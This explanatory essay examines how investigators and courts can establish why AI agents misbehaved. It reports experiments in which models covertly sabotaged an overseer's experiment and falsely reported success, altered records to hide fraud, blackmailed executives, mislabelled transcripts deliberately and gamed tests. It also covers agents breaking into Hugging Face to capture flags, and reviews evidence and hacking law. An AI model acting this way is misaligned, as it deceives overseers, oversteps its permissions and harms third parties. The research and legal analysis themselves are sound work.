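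Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the sentence, so that developers would discourage whatever the judge labelled "compliant", the rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. If the judges had merely misread the transcripts, the sentence about consequences should have made little difference. The judges also sometimes wrote that the honest label was "non-compliant" and that they would not give it because of how developers would use it.

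The reversed sentence exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it gives a judge inclined to protect the refusals a reason to choose the correct label. The prompt without any sentence about consequences is a better baseline, and with it Mythos Preview was wrong 27.8% of the time. Some of those errors came from a loophole that let a judge argue that a model had complied with its developer's principles by refusing an unethical order. That is a poor reading of the question but not necessarily a dishonest one. When the researchers closed the loophole with stricter definitions, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in only 6.7% of attempts, even with the original warning about training. In 75.6% it returned no usable label, mostly because it refused to choose.

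The researchers then went back to the looser definitions and gave the judges a third option, declining to label the transcript. The Claude judges declined in most of their answers, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. These wrong labels are the hardest to excuse, because the judges were allowed to decline and because such errors fell to at most 3.3% when the consequence was reversed.

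Small technical choices can affect such results. Opus 4.8 had seemed to mislabel only 50.0% of the transcripts when given a lower limit on how much text it could write, because it sometimes ran out of space before answering. The researchers had also picked transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as moral questions, so the much lower rates for other companies' models, such as 11.1% for GPT-5.5, don't show that those models are more honest in general.

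### Able to know, and knowing

The other experiments by Lynch and colleagues involve longer tasks, where it is harder to change only one thing. In one, Marcus, a startup founder, is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000. He asks an AI agent to tidy the record of the payment. GPT-5.5 replaced the entry with a vague line about reserves, although it had read a note from the company's lawyer telling Marcus not to send investors any figures without her approval. In 13 of 20 runs, the model altered or created records in ways that could hide evidence against Marcus.

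When GPT-5.5 changed the record, it never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. Lynch and colleagues point out that in a similar run it recognised the problem and refused to send investors the misleading figure. This shows that the model could recognise the fraud, but not that it did so in the first run. Under the Model Penal Code, negligence concerns what somebody should have noticed, so similar runs are good evidence of negligence but only indirect evidence of knowledge.

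Gemini 3.1 Pro left much stronger evidence of knowledge in a simulated role at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment that would stop a model from reporting on its own inner states, but the project lead had told it the decision was final. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It planted a file of zeros that made the experiment do nothing, then reported a successful run. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

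In 240 runs of this experiment, 12 models made about 100 unauthorised interventions and reported 88 of them to the team. The project lead had made her wishes clear, so the models were often knowingly disobeying her without hiding it. This further weakens the review test in the Kimi case, because a model that knows its user would disapprove may still not try to hide what it did.

### When nobody can repeat the incident

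All these researchers built their own environments and could rerun them freely. After a real incident, investigators can rerun one only if somebody kept the transcript and a snapshot of the files, and even then a live website or database may have changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model simulate the missing responses, but concedes that it is far from certain investigators could repeat an incident. It adds that AI companies have to monitor their own coding agents with few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of work.

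The attack on Hugging Face shows what investigators lose when they can't run such experiments. METR had hypotheses about the agents' motives but couldn't test them on the research model. The most useful experiment would have been to tell the agents, truthfully, that nobody would check how they had obtained their flags. If the agents had then left Hugging Face alone, a wish to fool the scorer would have been the likely motive for the attack. But repeating the original conditions would have required hundreds of agents and a convincing copy of Hugging Face.

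Even when investigators can rerun an agent, its behaviour varies by chance. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) say that this variation makes it hard to isolate an edit's effect. If an edit lowered Kimi's workaround rate from 13% to 3%, investigators would need about 115 runs with the edit and 115 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Im and colleagues avoid some of this variation by keeping one response fixed and measuring how an edit to the prompt changes the probability of each next token in that response. This requires access to the model's probabilities, and their full method also alters its internal calculations, so an outsider could rarely use it.

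Rates also describe what a model tends to do, whereas a court usually wants to know about one act. The blackmail figures show how far investigators can bridge that gap. If the instruction never prevented blackmail that would otherwise have happened, the share of blackmail runs that happened because of it is

(86 − 18) / 86 ≈ 79%

In a randomly chosen run that ended in blackmail, the instruction was therefore probably a cause. But these figures don't show whether a particular run was among the 79%.

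The gap matters less to a developer, who has to prevent the next incident. The team wants investigators to find out how widely a bad behaviour occurs as well as what drives it. For instance, it found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that changing the prompt rarely stopped the cheating, but most of it disappeared when the model played against a human. These findings can help a developer choose safeguards, even if the motive for any one act of cheating remains unclear.

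### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, in which case the experiment would miss real misconduct. AISI built a simulation so realistic that models couldn't reliably tell ordinary coding tasks in it from real ones. But when AISI asked them directly, the models could still distinguish alignment tests from harmless real work, because the tasks themselves revealed that they were tests.

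Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The post reports that Gemini models sometimes notice that a setting is testing for a particular bad action and take that action on purpose. In other cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro treated its surroundings as a puzzle or as a simulation without consequences. The same model accounted for 11 of the 12 cases of covert sabotage that Lynch and colleagues found. In 12 of its 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those runs, and in 4 of the 8 where it expressed no suspicion. These numbers are too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

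Researchers commonly respond by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, or by using only the latter. Singh and colleagues also distinguish *evaluation awareness*, in which a model infers what a test is measuring and adjusts its behaviour, from *simulation awareness*, in which it merely notices that something seems artificial. They consider the second less worrying because a model that doesn't know what a test is for has no clear way to cheat on it. Both responses depend on the model writing down its suspicions. Lynch and colleagues say choosing runs without such remarks is far from enough to rule out subtler recognition.

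Capable models may also be harder to catch because one that meant to do harm would probably act where it had an innocent explanation. The post argues that a weaker investigator can still learn a great deal about a stronger agent by watching it in many altered situations, since the agent would have to keep its story consistent in all of them. The team expects this to work for powerful AI systems but not for superintelligent ones.

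### Several motives or none

Even a perfect experiment might fail to find a single motive. Singh and colleagues asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a Myanmar company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs the model warned the investors, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the model never warned the investors.

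Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as that from removing any other single factor. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden changed nothing by itself but reduced whistleblowing once the researchers had removed stronger motives, so an investigator who tested one factor at a time would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

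Disclosure rates varied by recipient, which complicates the ethical explanation. Given the same files, the model disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model that mainly wanted to stop the surveillance should have been likely to tell the regulator. Concern for people with money at stake fits the pattern better, though the model may also have thought the board was entitled to know. The model's stated reasons didn't settle the question, because it endorsed many motives at once and the one it cited most often didn't have the largest effect.

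The post itself raises the more radical objection that a model's parts may conflict, leaving it with no coherent motive. The post also distinguishes the assistant, the character a language model has learned to play, from the model underneath. Something in the underlying model could influence what the assistant does without the assistant being aware of it. In that case, blackmail by Claude would be weak evidence that Claude is unethical in general.

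The team replies by defining a motive modestly, as a simple, easily described factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour in many different situations. It compares this to the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Laziness counts as a motive in Kimi's case if it predicts what the model does when there are fewer errors, when the task is different and when other shortcuts are available. If no simple factor predicts the behaviour, the model had no motive under this definition.

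This definition is sensible for anyone who has to predict what a model will do next. It is less helpful to a court that wants to know what an agent was aware of on Saturday morning, because a factor can predict behaviour even if the agent was unaware of that factor. The post similarly accepts that when a model tries to look successful instead of succeeding, it may be undefined whether a single run shows misalignment or lack of ability. Investigators could still ask whether, across many runs, the behaviour becomes more common when the task is harder, when nobody is watching or when the model stands to gain.

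## Whether logs and stated reasoning can prove why an agent acted

METR worked out the goals of the agents at Hugging Face largely by reading their chains of thought. The first disagreement among the views described so far is over how much such text can prove. The no-fault proposal would let a prosecutor use an agent's own words almost as a confession, whereas HANSARD gives those words no causal role.

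### Authentic, complete and still misleading

Anyone who offers a log as proof of an agent's purpose is claiming that the log is authentic (the system produced it and nobody has altered it since), that it is complete (nothing relevant is missing), and that the reasoning in it caused the action. Hash chains and numbered entries can support the first two claims but not the third, because they would also preserve a false explanation.

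Suppose the refund agent's log is authentic and complete. Just before the delete command, the agent writes in its chain of thought, "These 31 requests look like duplicates, so I'll remove them." Investigators rerun the agent many times from the point before that sentence, and it deletes the records just as often in runs where it never mentions duplicates. When they remove only the fraud holds, it deletes nothing. The deletion therefore depended on the holds, not on the supposed duplicates. The agent was not necessarily lying, because a language model is likely to write a remark about duplicates before a deletion.

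This log is arguably incomplete, because it leaves out the model's internal calculations. So far, analysing them hasn't helped much. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested tools that analyse a model's internals, and none predicted its behaviour better than the transcript alone. The same tests found actions that nobody could have predicted from the chain of thought.

### Hints that models don't mention

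Researchers have to know the real reason to check a stated one, so they often plant it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. Each hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata, pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Young checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason.

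Over 41,832 runs, the hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Which text an investigator can read matters a great deal, because by a rough keyword count the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers.

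These rates determine how much an investigator can learn when an agent's chain of thought doesn't mention a factor. Suppose the refund agent's chain of thought never mentions the fraud holds, and that before reading it, the investigator saw a 50% chance that they influenced the agent. Assume also that the agent never mentions a factor that had no influence. The omission lowers the probability to about 9% if the agent acknowledges real influences 89.9% of the time, but only to about 38% if it acknowledges them 39.7% of the time.

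Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, as any short explanation of a complicated calculation will be. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving the models more computation also made them mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a good defence of the models, but it is less useful to an investigator who has a single transcript and needs to know what it leaves out.

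### A motive that made no difference

A reason that appears in the text can also mislead. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the blackmail experiment, in which the damaging secret is an executive's affair. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For every sentence, they had the model start again from that point 100 times and compared the outcomes with and without the sentence's content. Models often reintroduce an idea after it is removed, so the researchers kept removing it until it stopped reappearing.

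Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four attempts. Removing them had a negligible effect on whether the models resorted to blackmail. Macar and colleagues measured the effect as the divergence between outcomes with and without these sentences, which is zero if the outcomes are identical, and got about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, both equally likely, 0.003 would be a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat to expose the affair, had a larger effect.

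These transcripts are much better evidence that the models planned blackmail than that they did it to survive, although a prosecutor would probably read the sentence about survival to the jury first. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding. They changed only the text, so something inside the models might still favour survival even if the models don't write it down.

Researchers have found that a model's reasoning can reflect an influence without mentioning it. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint had swayed a DeepSeek model, and for each one chose a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint. They then added that reasoning, one sentence at a time, to a copy of the question without the hint. The more sentences they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. In another test, a model decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical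 apart from the name and email address. Models almost never mention race or sex in such reasoning. But the choice of sentences, such as whether the model called a candidate overqualified, accounted on average for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between résumés with Black women's names and those with White men's names. The link was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

The claim that reasoning caused an action can therefore mean either that the text influenced what the model did next or that it states the consideration that made the difference. Proof of purpose requires the second. In these tests, the text clearly influenced what the model did but did not state the consideration that made the difference.

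### Deciding first and reasoning afterwards

Models may also settle on an action before they write any reasons for it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two small models, recorded just before the models began to reason. Given one case in which a model went on to use a tool and one in which it didn't, the classifier identified the tool-use case more than 90% of the time.

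The researchers then altered those values to push the models towards or away from using a tool. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. In one case, a user asked a model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool was a volume control. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards using the tool, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. An authentic, ordinary log of that run could contain every word of the model's reasoning without showing that the researchers had caused the action.

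This shows that a model can rationalise a decision, but not that it usually decides before it reasons. The request and the list of tools often make the right choice obvious, so the classifier may have been detecting an easy question. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept applying the push while the models reasoned, so they didn't test whether an early decision would last without it.

A harder task gave a different result. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model find its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose one of four moves. Early on, it gave the move it eventually made a probability of only 0.35, slightly better than a random guess at 0.25. By the last quarter of the reasoning, this had risen to 0.92. Its preference typically stopped changing about halfway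 through. When the text stated an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled before that point, typically about 523 tokens earlier. A sentence such as "so I'll go left" therefore mostly reported a choice that the earlier reasoning had already produced.

That earlier reasoning did affect the choice. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning from a different position in the maze, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the new reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a similar test with an agent that moved files after an announcement had changed which files were locked. With its own reasoning, the agent moved the unlocked file in 37 cases and the locked one in 4. With reasoning written for the opposite situation, it moved the unlocked file in 4 cases and the locked one in 39.

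*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that the difficulty of the task may explain why these results differ. A model can choose whether to use a tool without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning to work out a route. An investigator should therefore give more weight to the reasoning an agent writes out during a long, complicated attack than to a remark it makes before a single delete command.

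### Better than a diary, or worse than a witness

There is a good case that a chain of thought is better evidence than courts have about a human mind. The agent writes it before acting, whereas defendants usually explain themselves afterwards, when they have good reason to make themselves look better. Investigators can also restart the model from any sentence and see what happens, which they can't do with a person's diary. Courts listen to people's accounts of their own motives even though those accounts are often wrong. Young cites a more modest argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of thought can help people catch misconduct even if they don't exactly match the model's internal calculations.

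People who consider the chain of thought unreliable evidence can reply that jurors know from experience how people lie and deceive themselves, but have no such experience with models. The rates also vary so much that experience with one model is a poor guide to the next. Training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. According to Young, models that learned to exploit hints for reward in Chen and colleagues' training mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that misconduct is harder for people to detect from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

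Both sides have a point, but about different questions. A chain of thought is strong evidence of what information an agent had. Once an agent at Hugging Face had written that the user had authorised only the target server, those words were part of the text it used to compute its next steps. It could not then have forgotten them as a person can forget a warning, unless the software had removed them from that text.

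It is harder to establish whether the information affected the agent's choice. In three of the maze runs, the model chose to walk into a wall, even though it correctly answered that the wall was there when Okcu and colleagues asked it separately. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) similarly found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. If the refund agent wrote that the holds protected a fraud inquiry and then deleted the records, it may have disregarded the inquiry, or it may have failed to see that the deletion would affect it. The second explanation would be hard to believe of a human clerk who had just written the same sentence.

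### What an American court would ask

Courts have had little chance to decide any of this. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* still listed the first order directly addressing how to authenticate an agent's log as something to watch for. The closest rulings concern what people type into AI systems. For example, in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge ordered an expert witness's side to hand over the expert's AI prompts, and the district judge then suspended the order while he reviewed it.

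A party that offers a log would first have to authenticate it. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, it can do this by describing the process that produced the log and showing that it gives accurate results. A name on an entry may not be enough, since agents at Hugging Face could post under one another's names. METR's matching of posts to transcripts is the kind of proof a court would want. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, Losey distinguishes private reasoning from messages to other agents. A message that assigns work or shares a password is itself an act, so it can show what the sender did even if nobody trusts the sender's account of its motives.

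The rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements made outside court, applies to statements by a person, so it may not cover an AI agent's chain of thought. The text would then be easier to use as evidence, but the other side still couldn't cross-examine the agent that wrote it.

A log's completeness matters most when a party relies on the absence of an entry. In an invented discussion in ComplexDiscovery, a tutor and a student conclude that a missing entry proves something only if the log would have recorded the event had it happened. If the mail-order company's software saved only one tool call in a hundred, the absence of a delete command would prove almost nothing. The student admits knowing of no decision that adopts this rule.

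Proving that the reasoning caused the action would normally require an expert witness. In federal courts, the judge decides whether to admit such testimony under the *Daubert* standard, named after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* lists the main factors: whether anyone can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

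The error rate would be a serious problem for an expert who infers motives from transcripts. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three automated classifiers to assess the same 10,276 cases in which a model had changed its answer after being given a hint. The classifiers counted the hint as acknowledged in 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of cases. One model ranked first of 12 with one classifier and seventh with another.

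The disagreement was worst for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion. One classifier, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three language models, counted 97.3% of those cases as acknowledgements. Another, which used Claude Sonnet 4, counted 53.9%. They agreed on 56.5% of the cases, but two classifiers that handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on

0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 54%

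Young attributes most of the disagreement to definitions. The more generous classifier accepted a mention of the hint, whereas Claude looked for signs that the model had relied on it. An expert who testifies that an agent "admitted" its motive would have to say which definition they are using. The same challenge would apply to METR's automated count of the agents' motives.

Judges may not insist on precise error rates. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed evidence from software that analyses mixed DNA samples, without requiring separate error rates for different kinds of sample. Afroze criticises this pattern of leaving error rates imprecise. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence even when no expert presents it, but ComplexDiscovery says the proposal is still unsettled.

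Repeatability is another difficulty, because two reasonable experiments can give opposite impressions of how much a model's reasoning affects its actions. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence endorsing a maze model's second choice of move, the model switched to that move in most cases, even when it had been very confident. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, the sentences hardly changed the outcome. The maze model had to answer immediately, whereas the blackmail models could continue reasoning and override the new sentence. An expert could therefore make reasoning look decisive or irrelevant by choosing where to stop the model. The test is also of little use if the developer has since replaced the version that acted, a problem Afroze identifies in forensic software generally.

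The opposing side can check any of this only if it has access. In disputes about DNA software, courts in California and Pennsylvania refused to make developers hand over their source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court required a developer to disclose its code to the defence, under an order that protected its trade secrets. Source code alone would be of limited use for a language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The opposing side's expert would need to run the same version of the model with the same settings, and to read the full chain of thought.

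If the mail-order company's customers sued it, the company might not hold this evidence either. A party in an American lawsuit generally has to produce records that it controls, but it may be unclear whether a deployer controls logs on its vendor's computers. The European Union's log-keeping duty won't help soon because, according to ComplexDiscovery, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

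## Whether liability depends on the agent's intent

Evidence about why an agent acted matters in court only if the law makes the reason relevant, and the views described so far also differ on when it should. American hacking law requires that somebody intended the access, which is hard to show when nobody ordered the intrusion. Most civil claims require only that a company was careless or that its product was defective.

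### Why a hacking charge needs a person

Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the most relevant offence here applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it (quoted in *Tool or Intruder*, a 2026 note to clients from the law firm Ropes & Gray). Victims with large enough losses can also sue under the act, but they have to prove the same intent.

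*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026), a careful analysis by a software developer who is not a lawyer, points out that the act doesn't require malice or a wish for profit. Most of the act's requirements are easy to show in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents entered production systems with stolen credentials and obtained information, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and hire outside specialists. The missing element is a person who intended the access. In law, "whoever" covers companies as well as individuals, but not software. Voss says nobody at OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was involved until the attack was over.

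Parts of the act punish people who cause damage recklessly, or even by accident, but only if they intentionally gained access first. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor quoted by the Los Angeles Times, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If he means this act, prosecutors would still have to find someone who intended the access.

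According to Voss, the legal news site Above the Law reads the act differently, arguing that the models broke in deliberately and that this satisfies the act's requirement of intent. Voss replies that this reading would make the model a legal person. Gervais and Nay would dispute that, since they think a court can treat an agent's conduct as a company's intentional act without giving the agent any legal status. But in a criminal case even they would look at what people knew, and precedent favours Voss's conclusion. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, quotes a 2009 appeals court ruling that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

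A court that accepted the argument would have to examine the agent's state of mind closely. The Mondaq article describes a hypothetical trading firm whose agent was trained on a copy of the federal statutes from before 2010, when Congress explicitly banned spoofing (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to move the price). The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it extensively. It acts knowingly, which generally requires only awareness of the facts, but not wilfully, which requires awareness that the conduct is unlawful. If the agent's state of mind counted as the firm's, the firm's guilt could depend on which edition of a statute was in the training data.

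The refund agent probably committed no offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whatever it intended, because the IT department had given it permission to delete records. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them, not by misusing parts that are open.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

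The first appeals court ruling on the act and AI agents came on August 4, 2026. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it identified itself, but Perplexity declined to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued.

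Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that a website can withdraw a company's permission to access it even if users have willingly given the company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this rule to AI agents.

When the Ninth Circuit heard Perplexity's appeal in June, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report on Stockopedia. The court decided the appeal without answering him, by considering who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's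 computers and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". Because Perplexity had not accessed them, it didn't matter whether Amazon had given it permission.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The court worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct.

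The decision is less convincing about Perplexity's role. Amazon argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers chose how to navigate the site, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. One judge had suggested at the hearing that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, thinks the opinion invites courts to examine how much a provider does for its users. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he says a provider that crosses some still undefined line would count as the one that acted.

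The judges kept their ruling narrow. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. They also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against its own customers. Such enforcement can be a serious threat. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the hacking act against hiQ, a company that copied data from public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in 2022, when hiQ consented to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

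On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

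At a hearing on November 20, the district judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). A claim about employees' own conduct would avoid the difficulty about agents, because an employee can access a website intentionally. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by December 1 the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to go ahead. The August ruling depended on which machine contacted Amazon, so a court could rule differently on the same assistant on a device where it works differently.

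### Agents that nobody sent

In Perplexity's case, the user asked the agent to visit the site and, according to the court, also made the visit. In the attack on Hugging Face, asking for the action and carrying it out were separate.

| | Who contacted the target | Which person wanted the contact |
|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* | The company, as the court assumed | The company and its users |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The user, through a browser | The user |
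| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's agents, with no user's browser in between | Nobody |

OpenAI would find it harder than Perplexity to deny that it had accessed the victim's computers, because if its agents were tools, OpenAI was the one using them. But it could much more easily deny that it intended to. Calling an agent a tool helps to show whose act the intrusion was, but it also means the agent can't have intended the intrusion, and no other party seems to have intended it.

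Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from the intended target to the actual one, so a man who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. This rule does not cover OpenAI's agents breaking into the wrong computer, because the break-in that OpenAI intended was lawful. OpenAI is closer to a man who fires at a target on a shooting range and hits somebody behind it. He may have been reckless, but he had no criminal intent to transfer.

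According to the Ropes & Gray note, the Ninth Circuit left open whether a more autonomous agent could change the analysis. That might help a future victim if courts become more willing to say that a company "accesses" whatever its agents enter, but it would not show that anyone at the company intended the entry.

### What the government has said

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump issued on June 2, 2026, a few weeks before the attack, assumes that a person is using the AI to commit a crime. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, and gives "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a criminal purpose as an example. OpenAI was employing agents, but not for a criminal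 purpose. The order creates no new criminal liability, as A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out, so it does not extend the law to agents that act unasked.

FBI director Kash Patel made a similar assumption in September, when Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened a congressional investigation, questioned him about the intrusions. According to the Los Angeles Times, Patel said the bureau should pursue people who create such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it couldn't punish someone who had lawfully created a model that a criminal then altered. OpenAI's case fits neither description, because nobody built the model for crime and no criminal altered it.

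Attorney General Todd Blanche said his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law, but he did not say how it would treat a company whose agents acted without being asked to. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement in July, and Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own models. But by late September the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies had intended the intrusions.

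Older cases suggest that prosecutors rarely charge anyone for what a machine did unless a person was supervising it. Voss recalls a Swiss art collective that gave a bot $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random goods from illegal online markets. In 2015 the bot bought ten ecstasy pills. The police held the bot for three months, returned everything except the drugs and charged nobody. After one of Uber's driverless test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although investigators had found that the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Nobody at OpenAI could have watched each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board the way a safety driver watches the road.

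Legislators could create offences that require less than intent. The Mondaq article suggests making gross negligence enough for some crimes, or extending a doctrine under which executives of food and drug companies can be guilty of certain minor offences without being at fault. The US Constitution limits how far this could go. American courts are reluctant to allow imprisonment for acts people neither knew about nor took part in.

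### What OpenAI could have foreseen

A victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove intent. In Keith's summary, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the Washington panel Keith covered that lawyers are "coming for your company" rather than for the model.

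Much would depend on what the company should have foreseen. Voss cites the ExploitGym paper, which OpenAI staff helped to write and which came out two months before the attack. In its tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had found the other 90 through flaws it wasn't supposed to use. Voss takes this as a prediction of what happened in July, but using the wrong flaw in a test program is very different from breaking into another company. The warnings within OpenAI, such as the notes that agents had been leaving one another since May, are better evidence.

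The paper also reports that OpenAI's normal safety filters, when the researchers switched them on, stopped GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88.2% of runs. In the rest, the model did no more than look around. For the July test, OpenAI deliberately reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Some people compare this to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, which doesn't make the crash a crime. The comparison is a good argument against a criminal charge, because the filters would have prevented OpenAI from measuring what its models could do. It is less helpful in a negligence case, where a court would ask whether anyone had made sure the models couldn't get out of the test environment.

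Ayres and Balkin would also hold a company liable for an agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose views Voss reports, thinks current law doesn't allow this, because the rule that makes employers liable applies only to people. Under that rule, he explains, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles customers too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. If the rule did cover agents, OpenAI's would be more like the rough bouncer than the one who left his post, since they were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. Baker McKenzie is more optimistic than Weil that courts will apply ordinary principles of agency law to the companies behind AI agents.

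Weil proposes strict liability. He would treat frontier AI development like blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals, where the law can make people pay for harm however careful they were. By contrast, a security executive quoted by the Los Angeles Times says a tiger's owner is responsible if he failed to lock its cage, which is a negligence rule because a good lock would protect him from liability. Weil would also require developers to buy insurance as soon as they begin using a model internally. Participants in the discussion Keith reports doubted that insurers could easily price such risks, partly because different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

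No court has had to choose between these approaches in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had not sued when Voss wrote, although Weil thought the usual practical obstacles to suing were absent: OpenAI had identified itself, had publicly described weakening the relevant safeguards, and could afford to pay.

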